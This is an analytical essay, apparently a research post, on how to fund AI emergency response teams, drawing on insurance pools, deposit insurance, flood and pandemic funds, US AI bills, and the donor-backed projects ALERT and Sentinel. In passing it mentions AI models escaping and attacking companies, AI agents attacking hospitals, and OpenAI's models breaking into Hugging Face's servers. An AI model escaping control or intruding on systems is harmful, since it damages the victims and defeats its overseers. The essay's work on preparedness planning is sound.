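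A good payout trigger for an AI emergency would be hard to write. Counting infected machines could take weeks, and the developer might hold the only logs. A government declaration would be simpler, but officials may hesitate to make one. The courts are a poor place to settle whether an event qualifies. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion of cover, partly over whether the attack counted as an act of war. They settled in January 2024 (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

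### A decade without premiums

A pool that collects money in advance has to keep collecting it when nothing is going wrong. American banks pay into a federal fund that protects depositors when a bank fails. In 1996 Congress barred the government from charging most well-run banks as long as the fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. Few banks failed in the following years, the fund stayed above that level, and for about a decade more than 90% of banks paid nothing. New banks received full protection without having paid a premium.

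Congress changed the rule in time for premiums to resume in 2007, but the financial crisis began that year. The fund fell from $52 billion at the end of 2007 to a shortfall of about $21 billion two years later. To refill it, the government made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, about $46 billion, when many were short of cash.

The premium holiday seemed reasonable because the fund had reached its legal target and banks could put the money to other uses. But the target was too low for a severe crisis, and the government later adopted a long-term goal of 2%. Insured depositors lost nothing because banks could not leave the scheme and the Treasury backed it. A voluntary AI pool would have neither advantage. If it asked its members for three years of fees during an emergency, some would probably leave.

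If a pool suspended premiums because its reserve was large enough, the reserve would keep most of its value, but a response team that went unpaid for a year would disband. A pool that supports a team should therefore charge members a separate yearly fee for it, regardless of the size of the reserve.

### Would six companies join?

Suppose a response team costs $30 million a year and averts $60 million of expected loss, of which $6 million would have fallen on each of six AI companies and $24 million on the public. No company would pay for the team alone, but together the six save $36 million, so the team is worth its cost to them even if they ignore the benefit to the public.

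The table shows what happens if some companies leave and the rest split the cost equally, assuming that the team's work protects everyone, including companies that don't pay.

| Paying members | Each pays | Each saves | Gain or loss for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $5 million | $6 million | gain of $1 million |
| 5 | $6 million | $6 million | none |
| 4 | $7.5 million | $6 million | loss of $1.5 million |

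If one company leaves, the other five only break even. If two leave, the remaining four save $24 million but pay $30 million, so they would be better off closing the team. Yet a company that expects the other five to carry on is tempted to free ride, because it gains $1 million by staying and $6 million by leaving. Turning away non-members would not fully solve the free-rider problem, since the team would still have to act if a non-member's model escaped and attacked members.

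A law that made every large developer join would remove the temptation to let the others pay. Each company would come out $1 million ahead, and the public would get $24 million of protection without paying. The law would matter even more if the team were less effective. If the team averted $45 million and the companies' share of the benefit stayed at 60%, they would save only $27 million between them, which is less than the team's cost. They would not form a pool even if all six could trust one another, although the team would still be worth much more than it cost.

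Taxpayers could also pay for the protection they get. They receive 40% of the benefit in the original example, so they might pay 40% of the cost, or $12 million, from general funds or an earmarked tax, leaving $18 million for the companies. If two companies left, the remaining four would pay $4.5 million each and still gain, so the pool could continue. But each company would still save money by leaving.

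Equal fees would drive out smaller companies. If one developer saved $16 million a year and the other five saved $4 million each, a flat fee of $5 million would cost those five more than they saved. A fee of about 83 cents per dollar saved would leave all six better off, but companies would have good reason to understate their risk. A regulator would probably have to base fees on something easier to check, such as revenue or computing power, even though these are only loosely related to how dangerous a company's models are.

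Compulsory membership raises reasonable objections. Large companies might use the rules to burden new competitors, and a pool with no rivals could become wasteful. Fees set by a national law would also be hard to collect from a foreign developer or from somebody who has put a model online for anyone to download.

A compulsory pool may also be politically infeasible. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures in three rounds. The experts rated strict measures, such as mandatory audits and safety standards, as the least promising, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. This is only indirect evidence about a compulsory pool, and it is getting old. Illinois and New York now require large developers to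 hire outside auditors, according to Allen, so some legislatures have been more willing to impose duties than the experts' pessimism suggests.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers are mostly moving away from AI risk. Allen reports that more than 60 groups of property and liability insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their standard policies, and that regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Most of them use three standard clauses that became available in January. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Some insurers have written wider exclusions, such as W. R. Berkley's, which would bar any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could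 lose cover because of an accusation.

Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI may not do so. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use its exclusion clause. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, and Trout and colleagues estimate that these account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A hospital attacked by an AI agent may therefore be covered by its ordinary cyber policy, but it might find out only after a dispute. For instance, some policies cover misuse by a "user", and it is unclear whether an AI agent counts as one.

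A few insurers sell cover made for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were specialising. Some emphasised models that get less accurate over time, and others emphasised false outputs or deepfake fraud. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, including marketing, so it probably overstates what they would pay.

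The largest developers need far more cover than these products offer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers could cover. That warning may be partly routine, because companies have to disclose such risks when they sell shares and their lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong. But Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, also says the insurance industry lacks enough capital to cover these developers.

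Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, argued in May that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday claims, such as those over a chatbot's mistaken promise of a refund. But the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and it has not dealt with a disaster on the scale that concerns emergency planners.

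Growth in sales would also be poor evidence of readiness. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study Allen discusses, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. The insurers may even have helped finance attackers by routinely reimbursing customers for ransoms. Allen accepts this history but thinks better inspection and shared incident data would prevent a repeat. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes one of his inspection proposals, sponsored his report.

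### Few payers, little history and shared disasters

The pool of 1,000 companies described earlier works because it has many members with unrelated losses. A pool of leading AI developers would have neither feature. Suppose six developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The average loss is $60 million a year, so each should pay $10 million a year. But about 94% of years would bring no loss, and a single loss would use up almost 17 years of premiums, so a loss in the third year would bankrupt the pool.

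Retrospective assessments would solve that problem. The six companies would keep their money until one of them had a $1 billion loss, and then each would pay about $167 million, close to what a nuclear operator may owe for one reactor. Pooling would not help if one flaw caused a $1 billion loss at all six companies, because each member's share of the $6 billion total would be $1 billion, the same as it would have paid without a pool.

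Shared losses are the hardest obstacle, one that customers of AI companies also face. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues consider this the only truly new insurance problem that AI creates. A home insurer can balance customers in Ohio against customers in Florida, as FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, points out, but computer attacks can hit companies of any location, size or industry.

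The lack of a loss history is a less serious problem for a pool funding a response team than for an insurer, because the team's cost is mostly salaries, which the pool can predict quite well. Known AI losses range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and none was an emergency. An insurer therefore has little idea what the next claim will cost. Trout and colleagues suggest pricing cover from tests of how a system behaves, because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a reliable guide. Tests can show which of two systems is safer, but they are much less useful for estimating how often either will cause a disaster.

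Private insurers stopped selling flood cover after the Mississippi flood of 1927, and the federal government began to sell it only in 1968. *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy* (Marcoux and Wagner, 2023) explains that an insurer of rare disasters that hit many customers at once has to hold a lot of cash for years, which American tax and legal rules discourage. The government's programme can borrow from the Treasury instead, and it owes more than $20 billion. An AI pool that saved up for a catastrophe would face the same tax rules, and its members would probably ask for their money back after a few years without one.

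### Proposals for an AI pool

Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Allen objects that reactors are few, are in known places and answer to one regulator, while thousands of businesses use AI models in ways that nobody tracks. This is a strong objection to applying the nuclear system to every business that uses AI, but a much weaker one to a pool of AI developers, who are easy to identify and even fewer than nuclear operators.

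*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a pool of roughly that kind. The law would require the leading developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only, preferably through a single mutual. They could not use a pure captive, an insurer that one company owns and that covers only that company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, but a captive spreads no risk to other companies and gives no outsider a reason to inspect its owner.

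Trout's argument depends on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and prices encourage care more than the cover discourages it. He thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that hurt people outside the company, because customers and competitors do little to punish a company for such risks. A single insurer could also keep its standards strict without losing customers to a rival.

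Having one insurer would also help to fund responders. In the six-company example, a mutual that covered all six would save $36 million in claims by spending $30 million on a team. Six separate insurers would each save only $6 million, so none would fund one. If the law also made developers liable for the harm they did to the public, the mutual could save up to $60 million. Liability law therefore does much to make a team worth paying for. At present a victim may have little to rely on. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its servers. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models did and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, and by September OpenAI had not agreed.

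Trout and colleagues would add layers above the mutual, including bonds like those the World Bank used and a government guarantee for losses too large for the industry. Allen favours a similar structure, with the federal government paying only after the companies have. He cites a sketch in which private insurers would cover about the first $500 million and the industry would cover losses up to the low tens of billions. If six developers had to supply $20 billion, each would owe up to $3.3 billion, about 21 times what a nuclear operator may owe per reactor. A government guarantee above that level could weaken developers' incentive to take care. In return, the government could require developers to fund inspectors and a response team.

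In these plans, compensation costs far more than keeping a response team ready. Six developers could fund a $30 million team by paying $5 million each a year, without first agreeing on who would pay for a $20 billion disaster. They could add insurance later, when there is more evidence about what AI emergencies cost. Starting with insurance would be riskier, because without responders the fund could not limit the losses it had to cover.

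## Can the law protect public money for readiness?

A shared response team would protect the public as well as the AI companies, so taxpayers have good reason to pay part of its cost. But most legislatures decide on tax funding every year, and a team that loses its funding in one annual vote may break up. Governments have tried to protect readiness money with multi-year funds, emergency reserves, spending formulas, earmarked taxes and fees on industry.

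These legal protections can slow the loss of readiness money but can't prevent it, because a later legislature can repeal any of them and hostile officials can decline to spend the money. Protection has worked best where somebody with influence would quickly suffer if the money stopped. Sponsors of the main US AI bills have so far talked a lot about emergency powers but very little about paying for the people who would use them.

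All these devices try to keep a programme running until a majority votes to stop it, whereas an ordinary programme stops unless a majority renews it. If each yearly renewal has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of passing twenty in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A fund that needs renewal every five years faces only four votes in that time, so even if each has a 10% chance of failing, the fund's chance of surviving is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

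### Money for several years at once

The Dutch Delta Fund is probably the best example of a multi-year fund that has lasted. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953. Since 2013 the national government has paid for flood defences and freshwater supply from this separate fund, which has averaged more than €1 billion a year. Its budget covers about 14 years ahead, so engineers can plan a dike that takes a decade to build. Unspent money stays in the fund at the end of the year. A Delta Commissioner proposes what to build, and the minister must put the programme before parliament.

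The Dutch parliament still approves the fund's budget every year and could cut it, so the law is only part of the explanation. Another part is that millions of Dutch voters know they live behind dikes. An AI response fund with the same legal form would not have that constituency.

In 2004 the US Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attack. Companies had been reluctant to develop products that only a government would buy, and with the fund in place they could see that the money already existed. But Congress moved well over $1 billion of it to other work, including research and influenza. When the ten years ended, Congress went back to funding BioShield yearly and gave it $255 million for fiscal 2014, less than half its earlier average of $560 million a year.

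The Prevention and Public Health Fund fared worse. Congress created it in the 2010 health reform law as permanent funding that would not need a yearly vote. The fund was to receive $15 billion over ten years and $2 billion a year after that. In 2012 Congress took back $6.25 billion, mainly to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients, and it took more in later laws. In 2013 the Obama administration spent $454 million, almost half of what was available, on launching the new health insurance marketplaces.

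| Fiscal year | Amount promised in 2010 | Amount under later laws, before automatic cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2015 | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2018 | $2.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2023 | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |

The fund's broad purpose made it easy to cut. Legislators looking for savings could see billions of dollars promised for future years, and few people could name what they would lose. Congress also used the fund to pay for existing programmes, such as vaccination, which let it spend less on them from the regular budget. A law that protects an AI response team would therefore need to name the team, set its minimum staffing, and require that the money add to the agency's baseline budget. Otherwise the agency could receive $20 million of protected money and lose $20 million from that baseline.

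### Reserves that open in an emergency

A reserve fund holds money that officials can spend once an emergency begins, without waiting for a new vote. The United States has had two for infectious disease, and they show that a fund's legal form matters little if nobody puts money in it.

Congress created the Public Health Emergency Fund in 1983. The health secretary can use it after declaring a public health emergency, but Congress stopped adding money to it in the 1990s. When Zika arrived in 2016, the fund held about $57,000, which is one reason the CDC had to take money from other programmes.

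The newer Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund began with $50 million in fiscal 2019 and received another $85 million the next year. Officials can use it before a formal declaration if they judge that an emergency is imminent. In early 2020 it provided the CDC with $105 million for the first weeks of the COVID-19 response. Congress did not pass its first emergency supplement, of $8.3 billion, until 6 March. The reserve was much smaller, but officials could use it in January, when they had little other money available.

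A reserve of this kind would suit the first day of an AI emergency. In the earlier retainer example, twenty specialists cost $3.6 million for 60 days, so a $50 million reserve would leave plenty for computing and replacement equipment. The law should name an official who can release the money at night, and let that person act on a credible report. If it required a formal declaration, lawyers might spend the first day debating whether a misbehaving model counted as an emergency. To discourage misuse, the law could require the official to tell the legislature within two days how much had been spent and why.

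But a reserve funds only surge, so it pays nobody in a quiet year.

### Formulas that forget

A spending formula sets a budget by calculation. The US adopted one for disaster relief in 2011, when Congress capped most yearly spending but allowed extra money for disasters. Congress limited the extra money to the average of the previous ten years' disaster funding, leaving out the highest and lowest years, plus some allowance it had not used the year before.

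The formula worked well at first. Congress put about $7 billion for FEMA's relief fund in the regular budget for fiscal 2012, up from less than $3 billion in fiscal 2011, when it relied on supplements for the rest. But the limit fell from more than $18 billion in fiscal 2015 to about $7 billion in fiscal 2018, partly because the expensive years around Hurricane Katrina had dropped out of the average. Fiscal 2018 began just after Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. Congress loosened the formula that year, but in August 2023 and August 2024 FEMA still ran so low on relief money that it paused long-term rebuilding to save cash for urgent needs.

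A disaster drops out of a ten-year average after ten years, much as some communities stopped buying flood insurance about nine years after a flood. The average would work even worse for AI. If a country spent $1 billion on one AI emergency and nothing in the other nine years, the average would be zero once the highest and lowest years were left out.

A better formula ties preparedness spending to relief spending. In 2018 Congress let FEMA set aside up to 6% of what it expected to spend on certain disaster grants and use it to protect communities before the next disaster. Tying the two together was clever politics because voters reward relief spending but not preparedness. The programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, offered $500 million in its first year and about $2.3 billion two years later.

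In April 2025 FEMA cancelled the programme anyway. Twenty states sued, and in December a federal judge ruled that FEMA had ended it unlawfully. The formula had protected the money from Congress's yearly bargaining, but not from the agency in charge of spending it. By the time of the ruling, the states had spent months unable to start work on flood walls and pumping stations. A small AI team that lost its funding would probably have found other jobs by then.

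### Earmarked taxes

An earmarked tax can pay for readiness only as long as somebody keeps collecting it. Dutch water boards, regional bodies that date from the Middle Ages, raise more than €3 billion a year from their own taxes for dikes, drainage and sewage treatment. They now pay half the cost of a national programme to strengthen the main flood defences. Voters elect most of each board's members, so people who pay the tax can vote them out if the board wastes the money.

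The American Superfund taxes lasted only 15 years. Starting in 1980, Congress taxed oil and chemical companies, and later large corporations generally, to clean up toxic sites when the polluter had vanished or couldn't pay. After the taxes expired at the end of 1995, the clean-up fund's remaining money ran out in 2003, and general tax revenue then covered most of the cost. The Government Accountability Office found that yearly funding, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $2 billion in fiscal 1999 to $1.1 billion in fiscal 2013. Congress restored the chemical taxes in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023.

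The problem here was the expiry date. The taxes would end unless they were renewed, so companies that disliked them only had to prevent a renewal vote, rather than win a vote to repeal them.

Another American tax, on oil, pays into a fund for responding to spills. It has lapsed several times, once for more than eleven years, from the end of 1994 to 2006. Spill responders could still get money because the fund had a large balance and a permanent rule that makes $50 million a year available for emergencies without a vote. That was not enough for the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, and Congress passed a law that June to let the Coast Guard draw more. Still, the combination of a large balance and an automatic yearly sum is a good model for AI.

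### Fees on the regulated industry

The main difference between a fee and a tax is that a fee gets the payer something specific, such as a licence or an inspection, which can make the fee easier to renew. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, at about $4.7 million for a full application in fiscal 2026. The law authorising these fees expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it six times. Companies support renewal because without the fees the FDA would have fewer reviewers and their drugs would reach the market later. Congress must keep its own contribution above a set level, which prevents the fees from simply replacing tax money.

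Nuclear power is again the closest precedent for emergency planning. Operators pay FEMA somewhat over $30 million a year to check the emergency plans of communities around their plants and to have government staff grade regular exercises. FEMA divides its budget for this work in the coming year among the operators, so its income doesn't depend on how much electricity they sell.

Fees can also pile up unused. From 1983, nuclear utilities paid about $750 million a year towards a permanent site for their waste. The government never opened one, and a court made it stop charging in 2014. The fund now holds more than $40 billion. Nobody spent the money on something else, but the utilities' customers had paid for a service they didn't get.

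Even an agency that never needs Congress to vote its budget can lose funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a legal limit, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. It is hard to design stronger protection than this. But in February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, who wanted to shrink it, stopped the flow of new money with one letter, which told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter because it already had about $712 million. In July Congress cut the limit by nearly half.

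### The Pandemic Fund

International funds have even weaker protection, because no government can tax another. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, has given grants since 2023 to help poorer countries build laboratories, disease surveillance and a trained workforce. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that countries needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding for preparedness.

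The fund awarded $338 million in 2023 and $547 million in 2024. In February 2026 it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects, as Hossain reports, or about $25 million each. The three rounds together come to

$338 million + $547 million + $499.6 million ≈ $1.4 billion,

which is about 13% of the estimated need for a single year. In 2024 the fund asked donors for $2 billion more, and by that October it had pledges for roughly half, most of it from the United States. A new government can decline to honour its predecessor's pledge, so a fund that relies on one donor is only as steady as that country's politics.

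The grants may still do a lot of good where they go, because $25 million is a large sum for a laboratory network in a small country. But the fund's income depends on repeated appeals, which get harder as COVID-19 recedes.

A treaty could eventually help pay for international AI responders, but it would probably take a long time. The WHO's Pandemic Agreement includes a "coordinating financial mechanism" for preparedness, according to Global Issues' *The race to build a pandemic-proof world* (2026). But the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and countries can't begin to ratify it until they finish negotiating over virus samples. A coordinating mechanism may also only direct money that governments have already chosen to give.

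### Would a defence budget be safer?

In October 2026, speakers on a panel at the World Health Summit in Berlin urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a matter of national security, rather than as optional health spending. Health and aid budgets are shrinking, according to *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), so another source of money is clearly appealing. The international drug industry association co-hosted the panel, and its members would sell many of the products that a biodefence budget would buy.

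Defence spending is growing. In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise military and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Within that total, up to 1.5% of national income can go to purposes such as civil preparedness and network protection. For a country with an income of $1 trillion, that is up to $15 billion a year. An AI response team costing $20 million would take a little over a thousandth of it.

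But the label can distort what the money buys. Project BioShield's first purchases were mostly for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation, the threats that worried people planning for attacks. Sassmannshausen reports that the main cause of outbreaks is still the spread of disease from animals to people, which a defence ministry might reasonably leave to somebody else. The ministry might also prefer stockpiles to local health workers, and American funding since 2002 has already favoured stockpiles over staff. Poorer countries may also become more reluctant to share virus samples with an army.

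Another risk is that governments will relabel what they already spend. Italian ministers considered counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily towards the NATO target. A health ministry could similarly call its existing laboratories "biodefence" without hiring any more technicians.

The security label fits AI-assisted cyberattacks better than most outbreaks, because a human enemy may well be behind such attacks. Defence agencies are also used to paying people to train for events that may never happen. But a response team inside a defence ministry might need security clearances that take months, and might be unable to tell a hospital or a foreign developer what it had found. If a government uses defence money, a civilian agency should run the team and publish the team's findings by default.

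### When protection goes too far

The usual objection to protecting money is that it escapes scrutiny. A legislature cannot move it to a greater need, and an agency with guaranteed income has less reason to do good work. Protected money can also outlive its purpose. Germany, for example, still taxes sparkling wine under a levy introduced in 1902 to fund the imperial navy, which no longer exists. The government suspended the tax for several years in the 1930s but later brought it back.

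This objection is serious for AI, perhaps more so than for floods. A dike built to a good design in 2026 will still be useful in 2040. By then, a team set up to investigate today's models might be useless, or AI companies might have solved the problem it was hired for, but a 14-year budget would still pay for it. Nobody knows how likely an AI emergency is, so a legislature has good reason to want to revisit the decision.

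The common reply is to set an expiry date, which forces legislators to look at a programme again. This has worked for the FDA's fees for more than thirty years. But the Superfund taxes expired with much of the work undone, and BioShield's funding fell by more than half when its ten years were up. In the autumn of 2025, an American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown, despite having supporters in both parties. An expiry date can end a programme because Congress was too busy to renew it, even if the programme was working.

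Whether a funding law is renewed seems to depend on who loses when it lapses. Drug companies want the FDA's reviewers to stay at work, so they lobby for renewal. Oil and chemical companies gained when the Superfund taxes ended. An AI developer that paid for a response team would be more like the oil and chemical companies, because if the law lapsed it would save money at once and might not notice the lost protection for years.

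Independent review addresses the concern about scrutiny better, provided that somebody has to act on it. The Dutch programme re-examines its main decisions every six years. A shorter cycle makes sense for an AI team. An outside body could test the team every year, publish the results, and report after four years on whether the government should expand, change or close it. The legislature would keep control through a vote in the fifth year. If it failed to vote, the team could continue for one more year on the same budget, so that a delay wouldn't destroy it. If there was still no decision after that year, the team would close.

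Reviewers' independence needs protection too. If the team chooses and pays its own reviewers, they have a reason to be lenient. The legislature's auditors could hire them instead.

### What the AI bills would pay for

Three bills now before the US Congress would create a national regulator for the most advanced AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in early December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest and would place government testers inside AI companies.

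Funding has played a much smaller part in the debate, and an early draft bill was more generous than its successor. A June draft called the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, from fiscal 2027 to 2029, Roll Call reported. The centre could also have kept fees from licensing the private organisations that check developers' safety work, and paid technical experts above the normal federal scale. Its authorities would have ended after three years. The draft would also have established CAISI in law, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

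By July most of this had gone. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which gave the work to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the bill's definitions creates the post. The bill authorised no money for the office, gave it no special power to hire, and allowed it to charge only very limited fees. Yet the under secretary would have had 180 days to write the rules and would have advised the commerce secretary on emergency orders to suspend a model. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and the funding terms may have changed.

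The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would leave most of the response to the developers. Each large developer would have to publish a safety plan that covers how it identifies and responds to a serious incident "related to such developer". It would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. Even an excellent plan might do nothing for a water company whose pumps had failed.

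The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in the announcement of their outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the announcement mentions no budget. Penalties are a poor source of income for a regulator. In the US they normally go to the Treasury unless a law directs them elsewhere, and a regulator that relied on them would run out of money if companies obeyed the law.

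Timing could also be a problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but that most other measures would wait 18 months. During that time the secretary could halt a model but would depend on CAISI's present staff to identify which one. The June order against Anthropic illustrates the risk, because officials acted on a claim they may not have been able to check.

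Settling the powers first may make sense because Congress can add money later through the yearly budget, and a fight over fees could defeat a bill that has only just gained its first Republican backer. An emergency order may also stop some emergencies at their source, with little need for responders. But it can't repair a hospital's servers or control a model that strangers have already downloaded. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could add a budget then.

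A fee could cover a response team at very little cost to the companies. The July FRONTIER Act set its highest category at developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Six companies that only just met the spending test would spend $20 billion a year between them. To raise $20 million, the yearly cost of the illustrative response team, the government would need to charge

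$20 million / $20 billion = 0.1%

of that spending, or one dollar in every thousand. Following FEMA's method for nuclear plants, Congress could fix the team's budget first and then divide it in proportion to spending, so that a downturn in the industry would not shrink the team.

The MONITOR Act's approval system might give developers a reason to keep paying fees, as drug companies do, because a regulator without staff could not approve their models. But developers would then press for fast approvals, and in a quiet year managers might move responders to reviewing models and leave them there. To prevent this, the law would have to reserve part of the fees for emergency response and require unannounced drills. Developers would also have more influence over an agency that depended on their money, which is a good reason for taxpayers to cover some of the cost.

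## Could donors keep a response team alive?

Fees and taxes need a legislature to act first, but donors can back an idea years before any government takes it seriously. Two groups, ALERT and Sentinel, have tried to build a general emergency response team on donations, and only Sentinel got started.

So far, donors have paid for people to watch for emergencies but have paid almost nothing for people to respond to them. Lifeboat and air rescue charities show that small gifts can sustain expensive standby crews for generations, but those crews carry out rescues every day. An AI response team would probably need a few large donors, at least at first, and any of them could suddenly stop giving.

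### ALERT

ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, grew out of the COVID-19 pandemic. (Longtermists give great weight to the interests of future generations.) Jan Kulveit left AI safety research for a year to help run Epidemic Forecasting, a group that modelled the pandemic and advised officials. The group had some success, but its organisers thought it would have done much better if its members had trained together beforehand.

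Kulveit and technicalities (the forum name of Gavin Leech) therefore proposed a permanent reserve in *Case for emergency response teams* (2022). They doubted that the best people would agree to sit idle, so they wanted 30 to 50 reservists with other jobs, each more than 90% likely to be free for emergency work at two days' notice. Academics, consultants and PhD students seemed good candidates because they can often switch projects quickly.

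A small permanent staff would watch for threats and keep in touch with the reservists. It would also maintain a "dormant" legal body that had some cash and could hire people at once. Every year the reservists would spend one or two weeks together on a war game or a real but minor crisis. The plan was less clear about when to call them in, with a fairly low risk threshold in one place and a high bar for activation in another.

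About three years later, Kulveit wrote that FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had promised a grant and not paid it. Other funders declined to fund the project at around $200,000 to $500,000. He thought they did not see the value of preparing for turbulent periods, although they were spending tens of millions on testing AI models. This is one side's account, and the funders may have doubted the plan or the people. Kulveit thinks he could still build something like ALERT for about $1 million.

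### Sentinel

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, revived the idea on a smaller scale. He thought earlier organisers were wrong to seek a large budget first, because big funders are slow to trust newcomers. Instead he asked a few people for $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to *ALERT*, his appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects.

The project became Sentinel, which pairs forecasters with a reserve team that is supposed to act on their warnings. The reserve had nine members in mid-2024. ALERT had wanted experts from a long list of fields. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* instead describes the ideal recruit as a "capable stray", someone independent who can drop everything, perhaps because they have no traditional job.

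The forecasting side has done well. By November 2025 its weekly newsletter had 3,936 subscribers, seven times as many as a year earlier. Sentinel had raised $700,000 of a budget of about $1.6 million and had partly funded its forecasters, software and publicity. But it had not funded emergency response at all, according to *Sentinel* (rai and Sempere, 2025), the founders' appeal for the rest. They wanted four things for the response side:

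| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year |
| Alert system for volunteers | $130,000 to build and run for a year |
| Cash that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |

These add up to $425,000, about a quarter of the full budget. The founders say they gave response less attention in 2025 because money was short, but this is only partly convincing. Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year. It could have spent $195,000 on a head of response and three drills and still had enough left for more than a year and a half at that rate.

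Funders' preferences are probably a better explanation. Sempere (2025), in *Forecasting global disasters*, says Sentinel focused on forecasting and software "essentially" because funders wanted them. Donors can also restrict their gifts. Kulveit, for example, has said he would give to Sentinel only if it spent the money on forecasting.

Sentinel was still publishing regular briefs in mid-June 2026. In March, it still called itself both a foresight team and an emergency response team, but there is no public sign that it has hired a head of response.

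The forecasts are useful to anybody deciding how much readiness to buy. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year, as Sempere (2026), in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, reported. That implies an expected loss of at least

14% × $15 billion = $2.1 billion.

A team costing $20 million a year would pay for itself by averting 1% of the estimated damage from attacks. The estimate is rough, since individual forecasters ranged from 5% to 25%. It also covers attacks that don't involve AI, and the forecasters' historical examples were email worms from the early 2000s.

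Donors to Sentinel seem to have behaved much like the voters who reward relief. They can read a forecaster's work every week, but a good reservist may go ten years without producing anything.

### Could a volunteer team make things worse?

A cheap team doesn't have to achieve much to be worth funding. If the chance of an emergency is 5% a year, spending $195,000 a year is worth it if the team averts more than $3.9 million of damage per emergency. This argument assumes that the team helps at least a little. Kulveit likes Sentinel's forecasting but expects its response arm to do more harm than good on average, and if he is right, the team isn't worth funding at any price.

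Kulveit did not explain his reasons, but volunteers could plausibly do harm. They might publish a false warning that leads hospitals to switch off systems they need, or wipe a server before investigators have copied its logs. Officials might spend the first night of a crisis answering volunteers' calls. A weak team could also make funders less willing to pay for a better one. Kulveit wanted a new ALERT, so he was objecting to this particular team, and he had his own rival proposal.

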